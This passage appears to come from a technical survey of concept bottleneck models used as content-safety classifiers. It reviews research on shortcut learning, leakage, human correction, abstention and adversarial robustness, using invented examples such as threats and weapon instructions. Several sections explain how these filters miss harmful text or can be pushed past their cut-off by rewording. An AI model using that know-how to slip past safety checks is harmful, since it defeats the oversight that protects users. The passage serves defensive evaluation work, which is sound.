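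All 15 errors fall in two groups, threats without profanity and profanity without a threat. The detector gives "It would be a pity if something happened to your daughter on her way home" a 0 and "That was a damn good concert" a 1. It is wrong about every comment in these groups. A detector that recognised threats but made occasional mistakes could have the same overall accuracy and get most of these comments right. A random sample contains too few of them for a developer to tell the two detectors apart reliably, so the developer has to collect or write more.

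Nearly all the research on this problem uses images.

### Where an image detector gets its evidence

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input affects a score. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) drew such maps for bottlenecks trained on photographs of 200 bird species. Their main method, integrated gradients, gradually turns a baseline image into the photograph and adds up how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way.

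The test used photographs for which the models had scored the concept correctly. The saliency map for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird instead of just the wing, and the maps for "leg color" missed the legs with all three saliency methods. Independently trained models gave the same result as jointly trained ones, so joint training can't be the only cause.

The published saliency maps are not enough to support the conclusion by Margeloiu and colleagues that the concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the image. The maps cover only a few concepts in a few photographs, and the researchers themselves suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to the task. A map also shows where the evidence is but not how the detector uses it. For example, if a map highlights "kill" in "I will kill you", the detector may recognise threats, or it may also respond to the word in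 "this heat will kill me".

The bird labels may also be to blame. Every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even when the leg or wing is out of sight, so the whole bird is often the most reliable evidence for a concept. In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) tested whether better labels would help. They made images of three playing cards, treated each card as a concept, and trained bottleneck models to name the poker hand. They then measured what share of the positive evidence for a card came from that card's part of the image. If the evidence were spread evenly over the three cards, that share would be a third.

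When the labels were accurate for each image and the cards appeared in many different combinations, most concepts drew 70% to 80% of their positive evidence from the right card. In another version, each type of hand always used the same three cards, and most concepts drew a much smaller share from the right card. For example, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together, so a detector could match its labels without distinguishing between them. Concept accuracy didn't reveal this problem, since it was highest in this version, at 99.99%, compared with 99.93% and 99.91% in the other two.

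On chest x-rays, slightly less than 40% of the positive evidence came from the area that radiologists had marked, even for the best concepts. Labelling each x-ray separately raised this share for some concepts and lowered it for others. Those labels came from software that read the radiologists' reports, and Furby and colleagues expect some to be wrong.

### Changing the input

A more direct test is to change part of the input and see whether the concept's score changes. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) blacked out parts of images. For each concept, they measured the average change in its score when they hid the relevant part, and compared it with the average change when they hid a part belonging to an unrelated concept. The table shows their results for ordinary bottlenecks.

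| Images | Relevant part hidden | Unrelated part hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday objects | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

On the bird images, it hardly mattered which part the researchers hid. In one example, the model could still predict the colour of a tail hidden behind a black patch. The researchers explain that the model infers the tail's colour from the head or body, which works as long as the colours of these parts are correlated.

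The shape detectors look much better in the table, but they failed a harsher test. The shapes in each image were independent of one another, so there were no correlations to exploit, and every model predicted the concepts perfectly. The researchers then used software to search for the most damaging change outside the relevant area. These changes shifted the concept scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in the deepest networks. Hiding an unrelated object is probably a better guide to ordinary use, because the search is closer to a deliberate attack.

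Raman and colleagues also found that detectors became less sensitive to unrelated parts of an image when the training data contained more combinations of concepts. This agrees with the playing-card results. They support it with a theorem about how well a detector can do without any direct evidence of its concept. Suppose that s other concepts each have a value that predicts the concept with a probability of at least 1 − α, and that each of these values occurs in at least a share β of the inputs. Then some detector that uses only those other concepts has an error rate of at most

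α + (1 − β)ˢ.

The last term is the chance that none of the s clues is present, if they occur independently. With α = 0.03, β = 0.5 and s = 6, the limit is 4.6%. A detector for threats could therefore be more than 95% accurate by relying on insults, profanity and four other clues.

Hiding part of an input only works as a test for concepts that are located in a specific part of the text. A threat may take up one sentence, but "the context is fictional" can depend on the whole text. Raman and colleagues leave such global concepts out of their analysis.

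### Reasoning shortcuts

Some bottleneck models learn their concepts from verdict labels alone. These models can reach the correct verdict using concept scores that don't match their names. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

In a hypothetical case, a text is unsafe if it has either of two concepts, T ("threatens a person") or A ("reveals a private address"). Swapping the detectors makes the score named T respond to addresses and the score named A respond to threats.

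| Text | True T, A | Swapped T, A | Verdict from either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | safe |
| Threat only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | unsafe |
| Address only | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | unsafe |
| Both | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | unsafe |

Verdict labels can't reveal the swap, however many there are. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) states the general condition. If r relabels the concepts and f is the decision head, verdicts can't reveal r when f(r(c)) = f(c) for every list of concept scores c.

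The swap still matters because a moderator would see "reveals a private address" as the reason for blocking a threat. Also, if the organisation later decided to allow addresses and removed A from the rule, the classifier would let threats through and keep blocking addresses.

Other wrong assignments also fit the verdicts. A text with neither concept must get the scores 0, 0, but each of the other three kinds of text can get any of the three score pairs that lead to "unsafe". That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 assignments that fit the verdicts, only one of which is correct.

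The number of shortcuts grows if the model must also learn the rule. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for counting shortcuts in which both the concepts and the head may be wrong. For this small example, the count is 208. In the paper's own example, a model must classify the sum of two handwritten digits from 0 to 4 as odd or even. There are 64 shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

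Trained models do take such shortcuts. A bottleneck trained without concept labels to add two digits, a task that provably has no shortcuts, had an F1 of 0.98 for the sum and 0.99 for the digits. When the task was only to predict whether the sum was odd, its F1 was 0.90 for the answer and 0.09 for the digits. Another model, given the correct rule in advance, reached 0.99 for the answer but only 0.43 for the digits.

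Bortolotti and colleagues prove that verdict labels are enough to identify the concepts and the rule under these conditions:

- Each input determines its true concepts without ambiguity.
- The true concepts determine the correct verdict without ambiguity.
- The formula gives zero shortcuts.
- The head never becomes more confident by mixing two lists of concept scores that lead to different verdicts.
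- Training achieves the best possible fit to the verdicts.

Safety classifiers are unlikely to meet these conditions. A text may not reveal its writer's intent, an incomplete set of concepts does not determine the correct verdict, and even a rule as simple as "T or A" allows 208 shortcuts.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem identifies the concepts only up to their order and simple relabellings, such as exchanging "yes" and "no", so it doesn't establish which name belongs to which concept. Bortolotti and colleagues study concepts that start without names, so they count a pure swap as correct if the head accounts for it. The count of 208 therefore excludes eight versions that differ from the truth only in these ways. A developer who has already named the scores T and A needs some labelled examples to match each name to its concept.

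A few labelled examples may be enough to settle what each concept means. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) points out that one labelled image of each digit can identify the right meanings when the verdicts fit more than one set. In the example above, a single text labelled as containing a threat but no address would rule out the swap, as long as the detector treats other threats the same way. Threats vary much more than handwritten digits, so a safety classifier would probably need many labelled texts.

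Labelling every concept still doesn't guarantee that the head learns the right rule. Bortolotti and colleagues tested this by training on pairs of digits, leaving out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. The table shows the F1 score for predicting whether the sum of the two digits is odd.

| Labels used in training | Familiar pairs | Missing pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.99 | 0.01 |
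| Answers, with the head also trained on true digits | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Answers and digits | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| All of these | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The bottleneck handled the missing pairs well only when it had labels for the digits and its head was also trained on the true digits. A safety classifier could have the same problem if, for instance, its training data never combined a threat with an educational context.

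### Accurate verdicts from random concepts

Accurate verdicts are weak evidence that the scores match their names when the list of concepts is long. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) cites a 2023 finding by Yan and colleagues that randomly chosen concepts classified images almost as accurately as carefully chosen ones when there were enough of them. To explain this finding, *VLG-CBM* studies the extreme case of a concept layer with random, untrained weights.

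An image network summarises each picture as d numbers, and each of the k concept scores is a random weighted sum of them. Suppose the summary has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and the two scores are z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Half the sum of the scores is z₁, and half their difference is z₂. A linear head can therefore use the original numbers as if the concept layer weren't there, whatever the scores are named.

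The theorem covers any linear classifier that works directly on the summary. If w is its list of weights, a head on k random scores can copy it with an expected squared error of at most

λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² when k is less than d, and 0 otherwise.

Here λ is the summary's variance in the direction where it varies most, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Five hundred random concepts do not restrict a linear head if the summary has 500 numbers or fewer.

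Srivastava and colleagues address this by limiting how many concepts the head can use. They define the number of effective concepts as the average number of non-zero weights per class, and recommend comparing models when that number is five. The table shows accuracy at that limit for random scores, an earlier bottleneck called LF-CBM, and their own VLG-CBM, which trains its detectors on concepts that an object detector found in the images.

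| Images and underlying network | Random | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (10 classes), CLIP | 67.6% | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0% | 52.9% | 59.7% |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| Birds, ResNet-18 | 68.9% | 53.5% | 75.8% |

Under the limit, the random scores usually do worse than the named concepts, but in the last row they beat LF-CBM by 15 points. Perhaps the ResNet-18 summary separates the species so well that a few random mixtures are enough, since training can still choose the best five of 512 for each species. A developer should therefore run the random comparison on the same data and network rather than assume that a short list of reasons is meaningful.

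The limit has to apply when the head is trained. Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species in three earlier bottlenecks trained without such a limit. Between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed, compared with 0.12% for VLG-CBM. An explanation that lists the top five concepts of an unrestricted head can therefore leave out much of what determined the prediction.

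To run this comparison on a text classifier, one would fit the same head to as many random mixtures of the text embedding as there are concepts. Limiting the head to five concepts could be dangerous, though, because the single label "unsafe" covers many unrelated harms, and the head would miss the rare ones first. A separate limit for each category of harm would avoid this.

### Copying an opaque model's shortcuts

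A bottleneck trained to imitate a teacher model can also inherit the teacher's shortcuts. *AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, acknowledges this risk for its own method but doesn't measure it. In each round, the method finds the inputs where the bottleneck and the teacher differ most, and the parts of those inputs that affect the teacher's output but not yet the bottleneck's. It then adds a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active in those parts and helps explain the remaining difference.

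On two text datasets, neither about safety, the bottlenecks came within 0.2 percentage points of a trained teacher model. They used about 94 features to sort news articles by topic and 100 to classify sentences from medical abstracts.

In a safety classifier, the teacher model might wrongly classify profanity as a threat. A bottleneck without a profanity feature would then label the "damn good concert" example differently from the teacher. Adding the feature would make the two labels match, but the bottleneck would then reproduce the teacher's mistake.

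A threat classifier may rely on a feature that responds to profanity. A reviewer would easily notice this if the feature were named "profanity", and could ask why swearing makes a text a threat. But someone who names the feature from the texts that activate it may call it "threat" if most of those texts are profane threats. *AnyBottle* recommends testing a name with targeted edits, which is practical for a few dozen features but not for thousands, and having a person check the result.

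The text experiments also tested the names. One language model described each feature from the texts that activated it most, and a second used the description to predict the feature's activity on new texts. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.47 for the news articles and 0.53 for the medical abstracts. These correlations were higher than those for much larger sets of features, but a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in a feature's activity.

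### An audit procedure for text

A developer can adapt the image tests to text by editing sentences instead of hiding objects. For each concept, the developer lists cues that might stand in for it, such as profanity for threats or numbered lists for instructions. The detector's most confident mistakes are a good source of ideas. The developer then writes four versions of each text, with and without the concept and with and without the cue. Here is one set with invented scores for "threatens a person":

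| Text | Threat | Profanity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'll break your damn legs. | yes | yes | 0.97 |
| I'll break your legs. | yes | no | 0.12 |
| I'll break your damn record. | no | yes | 0.91 |
| I'll break your record. | no | no | 0.04 |

Changing only the concept lowers the score by 0.06 when profanity is present and by 0.08 when it is absent, an average of 0.07. Changing only the cue lowers it by an average of 0.86. A good detector would show a large concept effect and a cue effect near zero. The developer should also count how often each kind of edit moves a score across the cut-off, because the average change can be small even when a few changes are large.

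The set needs many kinds of threat, including veiled ones, or the audit will cover little more than threats to break someone's legs. Language models can draft the edits, but people who haven't seen the detector's scores should confirm that each edit changed only what it was meant to. This check is needed because edits can go wrong. One used to test Annotator Policy Models added a disclaimer but left the weapon and the instructions in place. Edited sentences can also be unnatural, so it helps to collect real examples of polite threats and harmless swearing too.

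The number of pairs limits what the audit can rule out. If removing profanity never changes the hard score in 100 independent pairs, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. The audit also covers only the cues that somebody thought to test.

Checking accuracy by group and topic can reveal cues that nobody suspected. The developer divides a labelled sample by topic, language, dialect and the people a text mentions, then measures for each group the share of threats the detector finds and the share of harmless texts it wrongly flags. Overall accuracy can hide large differences between groups. A detector that is right about 98% of 9,000 texts in standard English and 88% of 1,000 texts in another dialect is right about 97% overall. Small groups need extra labelled examples, because with only 50 threats, a measured detection rate of 95% has a margin of error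 of about six percentage points.

A gap between groups can have several causes. The detector may respond to dialect words, the annotators may have misread them, or the threats in one group may be harder to recognise. Paired edits can help separate these explanations. Ranjbar and colleagues, for example, swapped only the name of an ethnic or religious group in toxic comments, which tests whether the name itself affects the score.

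If the detector fails, the developer can add some of the edited texts to its training data with correct concept labels. The image experiments suggest this should help, since detectors relied more on the right evidence when concepts appeared in more varied combinations. The next audit needs texts with new wording, because a detector trained on "I'll break your record" may have learned only that sentence.

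## Correcting concepts by hand and abstaining when unsure

A detector that has learned the right concept will still score some texts incorrectly. In a concept bottleneck model, a reviewer can fix the mistake by correcting the concept score, and a classifier that estimates its own uncertainty can flag uncertain cases for correction instead of classifying them anyway. Nearly all the experiments on this use images or artificial data. The exception is a study in which people judged human-written emails.

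### How a correction works

A reviewer compares the text with the detector's scores and replaces any score she thinks is wrong. Then only the decision head runs again, so in an ordinary bottleneck the other scores don't change.

If the head takes probabilities as input, the reviewer enters 0 or 1. Some heads take log-odds, where certainty would be an infinite number. For the bird classifier, Koh and colleagues therefore used the 5th percentile of the values seen in training for "absent" and the 95th for "present". They also trained a version of the joint model whose head took probabilities. It responded better to corrections, but without corrections it misclassified 22.4% of the birds, compared with 19.9% for the log-odds version.

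A reviewer can also change a correct score to see what the head would do. Koh and colleagues stress that neither use changes the text. The new verdict is a reason to release the text if the detector misread it, but if the original score was right, the verdict only shows how the classifier would treat some other text.

To test corrections, Koh and colleagues had software copy the true values from the dataset's labels. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and had to correct several groups before accuracy rose much. They call the bird results optimistic because the software never makes a mistake and every bird of a species has the same concept labels.

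Independently trained models gained most from corrections. In the earlier example comparing independent and sequential training, suppose a reviewer confirms that a text gives instructions. The independent head then gives the text the correct probability, 0.90. The sequential head gives it 0.74 because it learned to discount a score that is often wrong, and it applies the same discount to the reviewer's correction.

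Two other x-ray results are harder to predict from a model's accuracy. A joint model trained with very little weight on the concepts got slightly worse when the software corrected them. A linear head gained less from corrections than a three-layer network did, although the two were about equally accurate beforehand. Koh and colleagues could not explain this. A developer who plans to rely on corrections therefore has to test them directly.

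### Choosing which concept to correct

If a reviewer has to check 50 scores for every text, she might as well judge the text herself. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which concepts to check. The simplest starts with the scores closest to 0.5. On the bird images, this rule halved the error after 12 of 112 possible corrections, while random selection needed 43. When one answer settled a whole group of related concepts, the rule needed 7 of the 28 groups and random selection needed 11.

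A more complex rule estimates how much each answer would change the prediction. It tries the concept as both present and absent, then weights the two changes by the detector's probabilities. This worked best on SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, although its advantage over random choice was smaller there. It takes about two runs of the head per concept, which is very little computation if the head is a weighted sum.

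Shin and colleagues also found that a fixed number of corrections helped more when they could be divided unevenly across a batch of images than when each image got the same number. A moderation team could similarly spend most of its time on the few texts with several doubtful scores.

No rule for choosing concepts can make up for an incomplete list. After the software had corrected every concept, the error was zero on the birds but still about 29% on SkinCon. In artificial data where the list lacked half the necessary concepts, an error of about 13% remained.

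Shin and colleagues also identify two common practices that can make corrections harmful. One is to set a concept to 0 when nobody can see whether it is present. They tested this on bird photographs whose concepts the model had all scored correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing, but the error rose to more than seven times its original level. A concept can be present without being visible, as when a bird's black wing is hidden in the photograph. Likewise, a moderator who sees one message from a long conversation may be unable to tell whether it threatens somebody, and should leave the score alone instead of entering 0.

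The other practice is to give every member of a class the majority's concept labels. Most black terns in the dataset have black underparts, but some have white ones. A model trained on majority labels can misclassify a white-bellied tern when someone correctly reports white underparts, and classify it correctly when someone wrongly reports black ones. The same could happen to a safety classifier if its developer labelled concepts by category of harm instead of labelling each text individually. If a polite threat were labelled "hostile language" because most threats are hostile, the head would learn to associate threats with that label, and a reviewer who correctly removed it could cause the classifier to let the threat through.

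### When a true correction makes the verdict worse

On SkinCon, corrections raised the average error of the sequential and joint models, regardless of the rule used to choose which concepts to correct. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too short and that the scores had leaked other information, which the corrections erased.

In the private-address example from the discussion of leakage, the classifier blocks a text that reveals an address only because its score for I is slightly raised. Suppose a reviewer sees that the text contains no instructions and correctly sets I to 0. The probability then falls from 0.98 to 0.002 and the classifier allows the text, because the correction removed the only sign of harm in the concept scores.

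Corrections can also do too little, because concepts tend to occur together and a reviewer may fix only one of them. Suppose a message uses slang to describe a weapon and how to build it, and both detectors miss it. A reviewer recognises the weapon and sets W to 1. I is still 0, so the probability rises only from 0.02 to 0.08, and the message passes. Correcting W does not rerun the detector for I, whereas a person who had just learned that the slang referred to a weapon would look at the rest of the message again.

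Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network that automatically updates the concept scores after each correction. It uses all the scores, including the corrected ones, to adjust only those that nobody has checked. Developers can train it on simulated corrections using the existing concept labels, so they need no new data and can add it to a finished classifier. The adjusted scores also determine which concept the reviewer should check next.

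On the birds, this method reached 93.9% accuracy after about 16 corrections, compared with about 24 without it. Correcting every concept gave the same accuracy, so the method reduced the number of corrections needed but did not raise the maximum accuracy. On the 50 kinds of animal, it reached 98% after 12 corrections instead of 19. The gains were smaller on photographs of celebrities, which had only eight concepts, some of them noisy, and accuracy stayed below 38% even after correcting them all.

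The bird results probably overstate how well the method works, because every bird of a species has the same labels, so a few answers almost determine the rest. Harmful texts vary more, and the network can introduce a new error by relying on a correlation. If most texts about weapons in its training data give instructions, it may raise I when a reviewer sets W to 1 for a history of the crossbow. Reviewers should be able to see which scores the network changed.

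### Leakage poisoning

Corrections can also fail when the input is unlike the training data and the head receives a list of numbers for each concept, as in a concept embedding model. Marking a concept as present selects its "present" list, but the network computes that list from the input. An unusual input can therefore produce an unusual list, which the correction doesn't fix. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) named this problem "leakage poisoning" in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*.

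The researchers compared the embedding model with an ordinary bottleneck on bird photographs, with only a quarter of the concepts available. The embedding model identified the species in 74.4% of clean photographs and the ordinary bottleneck in 56.5%, because the embeddings supplied information that the short concept list lacked. When the researchers added random specks to 5% of the pixels, the embedding model's accuracy fell to 24.1%. Correcting every concept did not bring it back to the level it reached on clean photographs.

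After all the corrections, the ordinary bottleneck was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones. This follows from the guarantee that equal scores get equal verdicts. Once a person has set every score, the head receives the same scores for the noisy and clean versions of a photograph, so the noise cannot affect its verdict.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a reasonable minimum standard: after some concepts have been corrected, a model should be at least as accurate as the best classifier that knows only those concepts. Their own model, MixCEM, tries to meet it while keeping the extra information that embeddings provide. For each concept, the head receives

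fixed list + (1 − H(p)) × list computed from the input.

Here p is the detector's probability for the concept, and H(p) is the detector's uncertainty in bits. The second list keeps 92% of its strength if p is 0.99, but only 3% if p is 0.6. The detectors were less certain about noisy images, so the model relied more on the fixed lists when the other lists were likely to be misleading.

MixCEM was as accurate as the embedding model on ordinary bird photographs and somewhat more accurate on noisy ones, where it scored 29.7% before any corrections. With corrections, it usually met the standard on noisy images, unlike the other models that compensate for missing concepts. It fell short on one dataset whose concept labels came from software, and briefly on the celebrity photographs. The researchers acknowledge that it may also fail when an image is too distorted for a person to recognise the concept.

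The remedy depends on the detectors' confidence falling when an input is unusual. If a detector misclassified an unfamiliar kind of text with high confidence, the second list would stay at nearly full strength. A developer who wants a reviewer's answers to settle the verdict should therefore use an ordinary bottleneck and accept that it cannot compensate for missing concepts.

### Conceptual safeguards

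All these methods improve a verdict after someone has decided to check it. *Classification with Conceptual Safeguards* (Joren, Marx and Ustun, 2024) has the classifier select which inputs to send to a person and which question to ask. The system starts from an independently trained bottleneck. Its detectors output probabilities, but its head is designed for hard scores.

The system first carries the detectors' uncertainty through to the verdict. It runs the head on every possible list of hard scores c and averages the results, weighting each list by its probability:

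P(unsafe | x) = Σ f(c) × P(c | x).

P(c | x) is the product of the detectors' probabilities. Three concepts give eight lists, but many concepts give too many to enumerate, so the system can average over a random sample of lists instead.

Suppose that, in the running example, the detectors assign a probability of 1 to the text discussing a weapon, 0 to it threatening anyone, and 0.6 to "usable instructions". The probability of "unsafe" is 0.73 if the text contains usable instructions and 0.08 if it doesn't, so the weighted average is 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.47.

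The system then issues a verdict only if this probability is far enough from the middle. With a threshold τ of 0.3, it passes texts below 0.3, blocks texts above 0.7, and abstains on those in between. Other ways of handling the score of 0.6 give different results:

| Treatment of I = 0.6 | P(unsafe) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Round it to 1 | 0.73 | block |
| Put 0.6 into the weighted sum | 0.40 | abstain |
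| Average over both possibilities | 0.47 | abstain |

Rounding hides the doubt, so the classifier blocks a text that has a 40% chance of containing no instructions.

When the system abstains, a reviewer can answer a question about one concept, such as whether the text gives usable instructions. If she says it does, the probability becomes 0.73 and the system blocks the text. If she says it doesn't, the probability becomes 0.08 and the text passes. She judges only that property, and the policy written into the head determines whether the text is blocked.

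To choose the question, Joren and colleagues estimate the value of each answer as

gain = q(1 − q) × (f₁ − f₀)²,

where q is the concept's probability, and f₁ and f₀ are the probabilities of "unsafe" if the concept turns out to be present or absent. A question scores highly if the detector is unsure and the answer matters. If the detector for threats gave the text a probability of 0.02 instead of 0, the gain would be about 0.10 for asking about instructions and 0.005 for asking about threats. The system ranks the questions for a whole batch of inputs and asks them in that order until the budget runs out.

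Joren and colleagues tested this on two tasks with birds, two with skin lesions and two with artificial data. The table shows coverage, the share of inputs that received a prediction, with τ = 0.1. In the last two columns, people could answer questions up to a budget of 20%, and the dataset's labels were used as their answers.

| Task | Network without concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Safeguard, no questions | Bottleneck, random questions | Safeguard, chosen questions |
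|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warblers | 100% | 74.0% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 100% |
| Flycatchers | 82.7% | 44.2% | 36.5% | 46.2% | 100% |
| Melanoma | 0% | 0% | 14.3% | 8.6% | 72.9% |
| Skin cancer | 0% | 0% | 36.6% | 15.9% | 39.0% |
| Artificial, less noise | 32.3% | 32.3% | 32.3% | 33.9% | 44.7% |
| Artificial, more noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11.2% |

The well-chosen questions account for most of the gain on flycatchers and melanoma, but very little of it on skin cancer. The last two columns differ in both how they handle uncertainty and how they choose questions, so comparing them doesn't separate the two effects. Joren and colleagues do separate them for flycatchers at τ = 0.05, where the safeguard covered 63.5% of the photographs with random questions and 84.6% with well-chosen ones.

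When no questions were asked, the network that uses no concepts covered more of the birds than the safeguard did. But when that network abstains, a person has to identify the bird from scratch. Judging by the percentages, the four image tasks probably had only about 50 to 150 test images each, so small differences mean little.

### The accuracy guarantee and its conditions

If a safeguard's probabilities are calibrated, it is guaranteed to be right on at least a share 1 − τ of the inputs it decides. Calibrated means, for example, that 90% of the texts given a 0.9 probability of being unsafe are unsafe. The guarantee holds because each decided text has at least a 1 − τ chance of being classified correctly, so the average chance is also at least 1 − τ.

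Averaging over the possible lists gives the correct probability if the concepts capture everything in the text relevant to the verdict and the uncertainties about different concepts are independent. Real vocabularies are incomplete, and a coded message can make it unclear both whether a weapon is involved and whether instructions are given. Developers can use labelled texts to check calibration or to choose τ directly.

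The running example's threshold of 0.3 guarantees only 70% accuracy, which is too low for most filters. With τ = 0.05, the system would abstain at 0.47, and it would still abstain after the reviewer answered, since 0.73 and 0.08 both lie between 0.05 and 0.95. The remaining doubt is whether a text with those concepts is harmful, and asking more questions about the same concepts can't resolve it.

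Calibration doesn't solve the problem of rare harms either. If 1% of texts are unsafe, a classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated and never abstains at τ = 0.05, yet it lets through every unsafe text. (In the skin-lesion tasks, Joren and colleagues balanced the classes, so this problem would not have shown up.)

A safeguard also sends an input to a human reviewer only when its detectors are unsure. If the detector for I wrongly gives a recipe for a bomb a probability of 0.02, the average is 0.09, which is below τ = 0.3, so the recipe passes without anybody seeing it.

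The classifier also needs a default for texts on which it abstains, because a chatbot's user won't wait an hour for a moderator. Refusing until a moderator has reviewed the text increases over-refusal, while answering lets more harm through. Joren and colleagues warn that abstention can widen differences between groups. If the detectors were less sure about one dialect, its speakers would get the default more often.

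### What 3,000 clean tests establish

A developer can also estimate a failure rate without assuming calibration, by testing the finished classifier on random texts. If the true failure rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)ⁿ. With 3,000 tests and a failure rate of 0.1%, this chance is 5%. A developer who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at most about 0.1%. One failure would raise that limit to about 0.16%.

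A rate of 0.1% still allows 1,000 failures in a million texts. The meaning of the limit also depends on which texts the developer sampled. If the 3,000 texts come from ordinary traffic and 1% of them are unsafe, only about 30 test whether the classifier catches unsafe text. If it catches all 30, the upper limit on the share it misses is about 9.5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the classifier would have to catch all of 3,000 unsafe texts.

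The tests must also be independent. Three thousand rewordings of 30 prompts provide much less evidence than 3,000 separate prompts. If the developer fixes the classifier after each failure and tests it again on the same texts, a final run with no failures no longer supports the limit.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to texts drawn in the same way as the sample. It does not cover new slang, other languages, or requests that a user has rewritten until they pass. Li and Huai's bounds on concept labels depend on the same condition, but the guarantee that equal scores get equal verdicts does not.

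### Whether people make better decisions with concepts

Most experiments on corrections assume a reviewer who is always right. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested real people. Across two studies, 705 participants made every final decision, and the model only advised them. In one study, participants judged whether human-written emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, they judged which of two kinds of sparrow was in a photograph.

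The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four levels of support: none, the model's answer alone, the answer with its six concepts, or the answer with six concepts that the participant could change. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. The table shows how often the participants were right.

| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
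| Model's answer | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

People did better with concepts than with no help, but concepts did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with the model's answer alone in either study. Concepts may have helped people notice the model's mistakes. When the model was wrong about an email, participants who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This difference was barely significant, and the sparrow study found no significant difference of this kind.

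About a third of the people who could edit the concepts never did. In the sparrow study, those who did edit them averaged 86% accuracy, significantly higher than the 79% for people who saw only the model's answer. But they chose to edit, so they may have been more careful. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that it can't be the whole explanation because excluding the non-editors made no difference in the email study.

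The email study is closer to safety classification because concepts such as "time pressure" require interpretation. Editing didn't help there, as participants classified 82% of emails correctly when they changed a concept and 83% when they didn't. Bogani and colleagues conclude that concepts help most when people find the task hard, can easily recognise the concepts, and use the controls. Moderators can usually read a text well, and many of their concepts are open to interpretation, so the first two conditions may often not hold.

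The editing rates also cast doubt on experiments that assume perfect corrections. Participants changed 22% of the email concepts that the model had scored wrongly and 9% of those it had scored correctly. If 10 of 100 scores are wrong, people who edit at these rates would fix about two of them and introduce about eight new errors. Some participants may only have been trying out the controls, and some may have had good reason to disagree with the labels. On the sparrows, where the concepts were easier to see, the rates were 33% and 5%. Developers can measure both rates for their own reviewers by adding texts with carefully checked concept labels to the review queue.

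## Robustness when inputs are deliberately altered

Some users rewrite a harmful request until a filter lets it through. A concept bottleneck might make this harder, because a rewrite can change the verdict only by changing the concept scores. Nearly all the direct evidence comes from studies of images. The studies of text cover ordinary guardrails, learned features and one system that resembles a bottleneck.

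### What the structure limits

Texts with equal concept scores get the same verdict, so with hard scores, rewording a text can change the verdict only if it changes at least one detector's answer. If each of 50 detectors changes its answer on 0.1% of rewordings, the verdict changes on at most 5% of them (50 × 0.1%). When the verdict does change, the developer can tell from the changed score which detector to repair.

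One wrong concept score can still be enough to unblock a text. In the running example, changing I from 1 to 0 lowers the classifier's output from 0.73 to 0.08. Only a text with all three concepts stays blocked no matter which single detector fails.

With soft scores, the decision head can turn a small change in a score into a large change in the output probability. In the private-address example, raising a score from 0.02 to 0.10 raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.98.

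*A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) distinguishes changes to the input from changes made directly to the concepts. An ordinary user can only change the input, because changing a concept's score directly requires access to the system, such as the access a reviewer has when correcting concepts.

### Neural probabilistic circuits

A neural probabilistic circuit is a bottleneck whose head cannot magnify changes in this way. Its detectors estimate the probability of each value of an attribute, such as the colour or shape of a traffic sign. Its head, the probabilistic circuit, has learned how often each class occurs with each combination of attributes. The model averages over all combinations, as conceptual safeguards average over lists of hard scores.

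Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, prove a limit on how far an attacker can move the result. For yes-or-no concepts and a safe-or-unsafe verdict, it amounts to

largest change in P(unsafe) ≤ Σ (largest change in each concept's probability).

The head adds nothing to the right-hand side. In the private-address example, if we averaged over I = 0 and I = 1, a change of 0.08 in the score would change the verdict's probability by at most 0.08. This limit comes from the averaging rather than the circuit, so it also holds for a logistic head used in the same way.

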